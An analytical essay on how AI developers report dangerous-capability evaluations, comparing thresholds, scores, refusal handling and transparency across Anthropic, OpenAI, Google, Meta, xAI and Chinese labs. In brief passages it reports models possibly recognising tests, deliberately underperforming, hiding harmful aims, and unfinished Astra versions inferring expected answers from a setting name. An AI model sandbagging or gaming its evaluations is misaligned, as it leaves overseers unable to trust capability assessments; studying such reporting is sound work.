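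The trial also only partly tests the real danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to it, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users might have got more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and that newer models may do better. The trial is decent evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful mid-2025 models were to novices, but much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026.

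### "Cannot rule out" and "as a precaution"

Evidence of this kind rarely settles whether a model has reached a threshold, so the developer has to decide what to do while still unsure. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having reached its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. It said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

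Three months earlier, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of that ability and had not treated o3 as High. The newer system may have been more dangerous, as a reader who saw only the two classifications would conclude, but OpenAI may also have changed its standard of proof. The same test results can put a model below the threshold under a rule that requires good evidence to classify it as above, and above the threshold under a rule that requires good evidence to classify it as below.

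When a developer says it added safeguards "as a precaution," readers cannot tell how likely it thinks the danger is. Suppose a developer thinks that releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards would be 19 times as bad as putting those safeguards on a harmless one. It should then apply them whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A developer that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should apply them only when the chance is above 50%, but it could also describe its decision as precautionary.

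"Cannot rule out" is just as broad. OpenAI used the phrase in August 2026 about Astra and the "Critical" cyber threshold, then classified the model as Critical on 1 September. To interpret the August statement, readers would need to know why OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out. Astra might have done alarmingly well, the tests might have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, or the testers might not have finished. An alarming result calls for stronger safeguards straight away, while the other two also call for better or longer testing. For the September decision, readers would need to know whether OpenAI had new results or decided to act on the same ones.

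### Doubt inside the company

Even precise test results may not contribute much to the final judgement. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. A survey is reasonable evidence if nothing better exists, but the formulas for chance variation don't fit it well, because people in one company share tools, information and perhaps hopes, and all 16 could be wrong for the same reason.

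A developer's written verdict may also combine its best guess with its doubts. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explained that this reflected greater uncertainty after incidents during cyber evaluations. Without that explanation, readers would probably have assumed that Anthropic had found that the new model behaved worse.

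Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the likelihood of many of its claims in words. It calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive harmful aims that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments for this, two supporting "unlikely" and two supporting "somewhat unlikely". Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one, but only if they are independent. Suppose that each "unlikely" argument alone would take a reader from 50% to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 30%. Together, four independent arguments would bring her to about 1%. If all four relied on the same tests, she should stay at about 20%. The report notes in its limitations section that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

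Outside critics may accept a decision and still not know how the developer reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asks what score would have shown that it had. He disputes Anthropic's decision on automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but he considers that model close enough in ability for the estimate to count.

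STREAM asks developers to report internal disagreement, and the most useful form would probably be a range of probabilities. For example, a developer could write that eight reviewers put the chance that the model had reached the threshold at between 5% and 60%, with a median of 15%. Readers would learn that the typical reviewer thought the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold and that at least one thought it probably had. They would also want to know what evidence had convinced the reviewer at 60%. Staff may be less frank if they expect their estimates to be published, and a company may worry that the highest one will be quoted in a lawsuit. Leaving out names would help staff speak frankly but wouldn't address the company's legal worry.

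## How detailed have published reports been since 2025?

In 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model whose public summary was thin, late or missing. The gaps differed, though critics often grouped these cases together. For example, Google at first mentioned its dangerous-capability tests without giving results, while xAI published scores without a threshold to compare them with.

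### Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. The announcement didn't contain the word "safety", as Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises*. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with promises Google had made. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, covering its safety evaluations and, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It had also promised in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how any outsiders, such as governments, took part in them.

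On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested it.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April. For ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, it gave the exact version of the model, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. It also compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated measures, such as how often it broke Google's content rules and the tone of its refusals. Gülen (2025) was therefore not quite right to say, in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, that the report omitted safety test results.

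The card covered dangerous-capability tests in one bullet point, which listed "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the work done before release. It didn't describe the tests, give their results, or state whether the model had reached a threshold. It mentioned no testers from outside Google, though someone reading quickly could have mistaken the "assurance evaluations" by people outside the model's development team for independent testing.

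Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He said results might be missing because Google had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold results until it released the model to all users. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family, because versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and that a fuller report would follow when the final version came out.

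### What Google added later

By 9 May, Google had updated the card to include much of what critics had asked for. The updated card defined Google's thresholds in words, reported tests in four areas of risk and concluded that the model had reached none of the thresholds. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The model had reached an internal alert level for cybersecurity, which Google sets well below the threshold as an early warning. Google disclosed this at least three weeks after the public began using the model.

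The update also suggested a third explanation for the April card. Google wrote that its tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a threshold. Google was assuming that if one model stays below the alert level, any model developed before the next round of tests will stay below the threshold itself. According to Google's results, the assumption held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one alert level but no thresholds. Readers may doubt that this reasoning was enough to justify a release, but Google could have explained it in two sentences in April.

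It remained unclear whether Google had released the model before finishing its tests, as Bankston suspected. According to the April card, the framework tests took place before release, but the May version didn't give their timing.

Google wrote that outside testers had examined the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it reported only its internal results and didn't name the testers. The missing results mattered most for chemistry, which the outside testers covered, because Google's own experts had not assessed the model's open-ended chemistry answers. Google also didn't publish the scores that would have triggered its alerts. The card gave the recalculated score on AI research tasks as 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution, but its text still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human experts' performance.

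Google published its longer technical report in late June, three months after the preview. Tables by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, draw on that report and a version of the card. They list details of elicitation that the May card lacked. In the hacking tests, the model could run Bash commands and Python code, and for the AI research tasks Google used METR's harness with few changes. The technical report therefore seems to have mainly clarified how Google tested the model.

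The dispute continued in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They objected to the delay, the minimal first card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had tested the model, according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name all outside testers and the dates of their tests.

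Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The company named the government tester in this statement to a magazine, five months after the release, and still didn't name the others.

The lawmakers' request about deployment matters most, because Google's defence depended on the difference between a preview and a final release, yet Google had already made the preview widely available to American college students. A risk assessment should inform the decision to give people access, so a report published three months later, however detailed, is too late for anyone who might have objected.

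### Meta, OpenAI and xAI

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. According to the Future of Life Institute's tables, Meta wrote that experts had helped design tests of whether the model could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. It didn't describe those tests or classify the model under its safety framework. It gave slightly more detail on cyberattacks, including the kinds of ability it had tested. The tables list no mention of automated AI research or of models scheming against their developers.

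OpenAI announced the same month that it would not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, because it was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. If o3 was below the "High" threshold, GPT-4.1 was too, provided it was less capable in every relevant way. But a model can score lower than o3 on many benchmarks and still match it in virology. OpenAI could have answered this objection by publishing GPT-4.1's scores on the biology tests it had used for o3, if it had run them. It had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which its own evaluation had placed below its risk thresholds. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvement had put GPT-4.1 above a threshold.

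xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and dated its card 20 August. The card had more numbers than Meta's. It included scores on four biology and chemistry benchmarks, two cyber benchmarks, and tests of deception and persuasion. However, the Future of Life Institute found no classification under a safety framework and nothing on automated AI research. A reader who wanted to know what xAI had concluded from a virology score would have had to guess.

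The table shows what each developer disclosed about biological and chemical weapons:

| Document | Mentioned an assessment | Stated whether the model reached a threshold | Gave scores | Described the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, April | Only as "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May | Yes | Yes | Yes, for internal tests | Partly |
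| Llama 4 card | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | No report | – | – | – |
| Grok 4 card | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Reed and colleagues graded Google's reporting against STREAM, and even the May version of the card scored badly, so these differences are all at the low end of the scale.

### What the two indices measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

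The index is meant to measure safety practices, but it relies mostly on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. An F for risk assessment could therefore mean that a company ran no tests or that it didn't publish the results. One domain, Current Harms, depends less on companies' own accounts because it includes outside benchmark scores and a record of incidents.

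The indicator most relevant to how detailed the reports are is in the Risk Assessment domain and concerns how openly companies describe their elicitation. The Information Sharing domain has ten indicators, including whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), answers the institute's survey, and has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could therefore raise its Information Sharing grade without adding anything to its risk reports.

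In that domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The experts found that Google's model cards were slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and one described "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. The evidence predates Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August, so the D- doesn't reflect anything the company published with that model.

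Changes in the overall grades don't help much in judging whether reports have improved, because the 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military work. A company could have published a better risk report and still received a lower grade. Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had fallen. The written findings are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies. Six months later, the reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations, but found little of substance to assess at the Chinese companies.

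The institute's tables of dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover documents from 2025, are more useful for this question than its grades. For eight developers, they show which tests each document described and whether it included baselines or details of elicitation. The entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 list specific tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, along with how the developers set them up. The institute found no description of tests in any of these areas for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

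The tables are better at showing whether a kind of information is present than whether it is adequate. For instance, they mark Google's weapons tests as having human baselines, although Reed and colleagues found none in Google's report. The institute may have used a later version of the card.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index more clearly measures disclosure. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM (2025) collected reports on 13 companies' flagship models. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own, and the Stanford team wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The index covers companies as varied as IBM and the image generator Midjourney, and it assesses transparency in general, so a company could score well by being open about its data and business practices while publishing little on weapons. It also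 can't show what has happened in 2026, because the models it assessed, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, are too old.

### A count of Chinese releases

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The Indian Express reports that the count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models, or 3.6%. For nine of the 31, or about 1% of all releases, the result was available at or before launch.

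The researchers accepted a wide range of results, including tests of toxicity, privacy and refusals, so even the 31 may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The news coverage doesn't explain the remaining 13, which fall in neither group. The researchers also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

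Some of the counting rules lower the percentage. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 116 research models, and the researchers didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. Under the second rule, a developer that released one model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest would score 10%. The period also begins more than two years before any AI company started publishing safety frameworks.

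SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are. GPT-4.1 would presumably count against OpenAI under the same method, and Google's policy of publishing one full report per model family could also lower its score. Given what the Future of Life Institute found, an American figure would probably still be much higher for recent flagship models, but nobody seems to have calculated it. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the percentages to rank the Chinese companies by safety, because the companies name and count their model versions differently.

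The count also doesn't show that the companies skipped the tests. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek, in a general document about its models, describes carrying out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. SemiAnalysis didn't count such statements because they contain no result for a particular model. Some testing also happens outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has run since April 2024.

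Chinese developers' testing for catastrophic risk may be limited, though. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based partly on conversations at a Chinese AI conference, found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Chinese regulators focus mainly on information security and on whether AI output follows the state's content rules. A company that tests only what regulators ask about may have few results on weapons or loss of control to publish. Some interviewees also argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing.

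### Who has more to read now?

Reports by the three leading American developers have become more detailed since April 2025. Google's reporting went from a bullet point to thresholds and scores within a month, and the company later published a separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro. The Future of Life Institute found no tests of chemical risk in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a year later the company's card for Mythos 5.1 included ratings by three chemistry experts who disagreed. The Mythos card includes some of the evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, which none of the thin summaries of 2025 did.

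Most of this detail concerns tests that developers run and interpret themselves. The 2026 index found that no company had conducted an uplift study on the flagship model the index assessed, and its 2025 edition had already criticised Anthropic for leaving one out of its latest assessment. There were also almost no independent reviews of the developers' own evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of new models. The outside testers finished after OpenAI's staff had been using the models widely for some time.

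Progress elsewhere has been much less even. Meta's reporting has improved. By June 2026, xAI had published some results but still had none for whole areas of risk. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have given people choosing a model almost no information about its risks. This particularly affects downstream developers, who may build a product on one of these models and have to judge its risks without the original developer's test results.

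## What can a reader judge from three recent reports?

A more detailed report is useful only if it contains what readers need to check the developer's conclusion. Seven items matter most, and several of them come from STREAM:

1. the threshold, in plain terms;
2. the result, with the number of test items;
3. a baseline;
4. the version of the model and the safeguards that were on;
5. the elicitation;
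6. the uncertainty;
7. the reasoning that led from the results to the conclusion, and what would have changed it.

Three documents show how much of this leading developers publish about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025 and is no longer Google's latest reporting.

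Google revised its safety framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. The new report's section on these weapons has a separate heading for whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, which the older report's equivalent section lacks. Google's conclusions may also have changed. In July 2026, a Google DeepMind vice president said the company had not yet reached a critical capability level, its term for a threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google couldn't rule out that the new model had reached various thresholds. He also had no way to interpret many scores in the 217-page report.

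The ratings below are one reader's judgement and cover one area of risk. They are based only on the text of the relevant parts, so a number missing there may appear in a chart or elsewhere in the document. A developer may also have done work that it didn't describe.

| Item | Mythos 5.1 card (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro report (November 2025, older) |
|---|---|---|---|
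| Threshold | Yes (pp. 15–16) | Yes (section 10.1.1) | Partly: no definition of "severe scale" or the "reference scenarios" (p. 6) |
| Result and number of items | Partly: several scores, but no question count for the main virology test (pp. 19–31) | Yes (10.1.1.1–10.1.1.2) | No: conclusions in words, with scores only in a chart (pp. 5–8) |
| Baseline | Partly: human scores for two of five automated tests (pp. 22–26) | Partly: human scores for all four "High" tests, none for the "Critical" ones (10.1.1.1–10.1.1.2) | Partly: web search and earlier Gemini models, no human scores (pp. 6–7) |
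| Version and safeguards | Partly: conflicting statements about the version (pp. 15, 17) | Partly: some helpful-only scores, but filter settings only for an outside tester (10.1.1.2, 10.1.1.4) | Partly: mostly an earlier version, safeguards not mentioned (p. 6) |
| Elicitation | Partly: detailed for the two design tests, thin for the others (pp. 19, 22, 25, 30) | Partly: tools for some tests, no token budgets or numbers of attempts (10.1–10.1.1.2) | Partly: repeated questions with shuffled answers, no tools or budgets (p. 7) |
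| Uncertainty | Partly: intervals or spread for most tests, and doubts in words (pp. 24–32) | Partly: scores with and without refusals, no intervals (10.1–10.1.1.1) | Partly: in words only (pp. 4, 6, 8) |
| Reasoning and what would have changed it | Partly: full reasoning, no conditions (pp. 32–33) | Partly: a cut-off for each test, but no rule for combining them (10.1.1) | Partly: brief reasoning, no conditions (pp. 6–8) |

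### One virology test in three documents

All three developers used the same test, SecureBio's questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, which makes their reporting easy to compare.

OpenAI used the harder form of the test, as SecureBio recommends, and states that it had 322 questions. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its cut-off at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals counted as correct. A pre-release version scored 57.8% when SecureBio tested it and left refusals out. A reader can tell that Astra did much better than most experts, whichever way the testers counted refusals.

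Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, the same as the experts' average, but doesn't give the number of questions. It had also changed how it ran the test. It considers the new method equivalent to the old one, but reports enough for readers to question this. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old method and 0.55 with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their ranking. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right. If it used the same 322 questions as OpenAI, chance alone makes each score uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction.

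Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro's performance on this test showed "no statistically significant changes" from earlier Gemini models, and gives the scores only in a chart. A reader who doesn't know how those earlier models compared with virologists can't tell whether the lack of change is good news.

Readers can also use the number of questions to estimate a margin of error when the developer doesn't state one. Astra missed OpenAI's cut-off on only one of the four tests for the "High" threshold, a set of 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. It scored 45%, with refusals counted as correct, against a cut-off of 54%. With 108 questions, that score is uncertain by about nine points in each direction, so Astra may have missed the cut-off only narrowly.

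### What happened to the refusals

In the invented virology test, 80 hidden refusals may have kept the model below the cut-off. The Astra card reports a real case that is more extreme. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory, with a cut-off of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

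Because OpenAI published both scores, a reader can work out how accurate Astra was on the questions it answered. The scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, so Astra avoided answering about 16. Of the 44 it answered, it got 38 right, or 86%. This is still above the cut-off, which supports OpenAI's decision to treat the result as a pass. A summary with only the first score would have pointed to the opposite conclusion.

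Anthropic dealt with refusals by running some tests on an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. This is a sensible method, but the card is unclear about where Anthropic used it. Anthropic writes on page 15 that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but on page 17 that several scores came from the earlier version. It says the two design tests used the final version, but not which version produced each virology score. The model scored 0.81 on one of the long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, so a small difference between the versions could have changed the result.

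Google DeepMind doesn't mention refusals in its discussion of these weapons. It ran its full set of tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and did limited further testing on the final one. If the earlier version refused many questions, that might be why its answers lacked detail. Lack of detail was one of Google's main grounds for concluding that the model was below the threshold, so one sentence about refusals would have been very useful.

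### Conclusions an expert could dispute

The Mythos 5.1 card gives readers enough evidence to argue about whether the model reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but on four of the five automated tests the model exceeded at least one of the company's marks for notable performance. One of these tests was a sequence-design task, on which Anthropic judged that the model matched the top performers among 57 people from the American biotechnology labour market.

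Anthropic gave more weight to the people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. No expert gave it the top rating, which meant help comparable to that of a world-leading specialist.

A critic could cite an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist instead. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The critic could argue that this is close to what CB-2 describes.

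Anthropic can reasonably reply that five teams are very few and that the specialists noticed technical problems the model missed. Someone with a doctorate in plant disease is also presumably easier to replace than one of the world's few leading specialists in a type of weapon. The card gives both sides specific details to argue about, though it doesn't settle the question.

Experts could also dispute OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below "Critical" in biology. A model reaches this threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra missed the cut-off on all of them. Its best scores on three were 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against 9.40.

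OpenAI admits that three of those cut-offs were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but doesn't report how much the experts disagreed. If five of the 14 had preferred a cut-off of 0.40 on the second test, for instance, Astra's score would look much less reassuring.

A critic could also question whether prediction tests can rule out the second half of the threshold, because predicting an experiment's outcome is only one part of an engineering process. SecureBio gave Astra longer tasks, and two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to complete a protein-design task within the limits on time and computing power. That task is far from the whole process, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed this result against its own four tests.

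An expert could most usefully question a change of method in the older Gemini report. According to Google DeepMind, an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the early-warning alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the threshold itself. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert.

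But Gemini 3 Pro was not a weaker model, since Google reports significant improvements on a set of biology tests, including a notable one over Deep Think on one part. The more reassuring result may come from the new method. That method may well be better, as Google believes, but an expert could fairly ask whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert. She couldn't work out the answer, because Google gives neither the old nor the new alert value.

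### Conclusions readers must take on trust

The people who found the disqualifying weaknesses mostly used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat worse in these respects. Anthropic writes that similar weaknesses are "readily observed" in the released version, but gives no count or comparison. This is the most important claim about the model that outsiders can't check, because if the released version made far fewer of these mistakes, the case that it is below CB-2 would be weaker. Anthropic could have addressed this by having a few of the same experts repeat some harmless tasks with both versions and publishing their ratings.

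With Astra, readers have to trust OpenAI's method of spotting refusals, because OpenAI uses automated probes and doesn't report their accuracy in this part of the card. If the probes missed a refusal, OpenAI would have counted it as a wrong answer, and the adjusted score would be too low. Readers also can't interpret the results of a protein test that OpenAI is retiring. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI discloses that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting how many correct answers to expect. But that flaw in the test should have raised scores, and OpenAI doesn't explain the zeros.

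Readers have to take much more of the Gemini 3 Pro assessment on trust. Google DeepMind reports that the model's answers were accurate but lacked the novelty and detail that an attacker with limited resources would need. It gives no ratings and doesn't say how many experts took part or how far they agreed. It also reports that outside testers reached consistent conclusions, but doesn't name the testers in this part of the report. An expert who thought the model was dangerous would have very few specifics to challenge, apart from the change in method.

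Google also calls preliminary results from a randomised trial with laboratory novices "a useful signal", but does not say what they were. This was probably the trial Hong and colleagues later published, whose results were too imprecise to show whether AI helped. A reader of Google's report would probably have assumed the signal was reassuring. In its assessment of Astra, OpenAI similarly mentions earlier laboratory studies without giving their results, although it acknowledges that further studies might change its conclusion.

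An expert could use OpenAI's report, which is the easiest of the three to check against numbers, and Anthropic's, which explains most fully why the company discounted some of its own results.

### Do the opening summaries include the caveats?

Many people will read only the first few pages of these documents. Anthropic's executive summary covers both of its chemical and biological thresholds in two sentences. It includes the caveat that the company holds its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty", but leaves out the doubt about the helpful-only version.

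The summary is more definite than the body about CB-1, the lower threshold. Anthropic writes on page 2 that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". On page 15, it writes that this is difficult to determine with full confidence and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. On page 23, the results support only the view that the model "may cross" the threshold. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had established that the model has a dangerous ability, when it had decided to assume so.

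The summary also sets a slightly lower threshold than the body. In the body, a CB-1 model can "significantly" help people to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it. In the summary, it can "meaningfully" help them to synthesise a known weapon. Someone who compared the summary with another company's could therefore misjudge both Anthropic's threshold and its confidence that the model had reached it.

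The older Gemini report has no separate executive summary. The closest thing to one is a results section on pages 4 and 5, where Google DeepMind repeats its main conclusion in almost the same words as in the body. It also discloses the earlier model's alert and the revised framework there, so readers don't have to search for the most debatable point. The results table gives numbers for cybersecurity, where the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in one set and none of 13 in another, but describes the results for chemical and biological weapons only in words. The warning that tests of this kind are often "highly uncertain proxies" for real harm doesn't appear until page 8.

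OpenAI's opening summary has the largest gap. It lists the seven "most important things to know" about the safety of the launch, including Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, but doesn't mention biology or chemistry. Astra's "High" rating for biology and chemistry doesn't appear until section 10. OpenAI also published the summary separately, as *Safety Overview*, so some people will have read it without the card.

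OpenAI may have left this out because it wasn't new. It first treated a system as "High" in biology in July 2025, whereas no earlier model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. Putting new findings first is reasonable, but someone who has never read an OpenAI card doesn't know which findings are new. One more sentence would have been enough: "As a precaution, we treat Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological and chemical threats, because it passed our cut-off on three of four tests."

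## Are longer reports more informative?

The length of a system card is a poor guide to how much material it contains on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is about four times as long as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a month later. Yet the cards' main sections on catastrophic risk are nearly the same length.

### Where the pages go

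Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and their accompanying release pages and evaluation reports. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or two hours' reading at 250 words a minute. That average presumably leaves out the shorter model cards, since 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words.

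The table shows how many pages three recent cards give to weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, including the safeguards described in the same sections:

| Card | Total pages | Main catastrophic-risk sections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 245 | 38 pages (16–53) | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 317 | 54 pages (15–68) | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 80 | 48 pages (32–79) | 60% |

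Both Anthropic page totals are for corrected copies. The Mythos Preview card had 244 pages before Anthropic added a page of corrections, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports 319 pages for the copy of the Fable 5 card it used.

Anthropic's Fable 5 card has 12 pages on cyberattack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has 11. Much of the Anthropic card's extra length covers other subjects, including 56 pages on ordinary abilities such as coding and 34 on model welfare (whether the model has experiences that matter morally). But the card also has 119 pages on how the model behaves, including whether it acts against people's intentions, which matters to readers worried about loss of control. OpenAI's equivalent section has about 17 pages.

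### Seven pages out of 244

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive use. In a hostile review, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security blogger flyingpenguin complains that only seven of the system card's 244 pages support the claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

The count is right, since the cyber section runs from page 47 to 53. It is slightly unfair, because Anthropic also explains the decision on pages 10, 13 and 14 and gives fuller findings in a separate blog post. Still, the same card has 20 pages on staff members' impressions of the model, including about two on how it responds to someone who repeatedly types "hi", and 39 pages on the model's welfare.

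The blogger's more serious complaint is that those seven pages don't state how many unknown flaws the model had found or how severe they were, and include no independent reproduction of the results. Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands appeared only in the launch posts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a much more sympathetic reader, skipped the cyber section in his first review, *Claude Mythos*, because he thought the card was the wrong place to learn what the model could do. He took Anthropic's word on that, partly because large technology companies were cooperating with the project.

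Yet flyingpenguin also drew a strong argument from the seven pages. In one test, the model made 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, without the browser's usual defences. It gained full control in 72.4% of attempts. Anthropic disclosed that almost every success relied on the same two flaws and that, when it repeated the test without them, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

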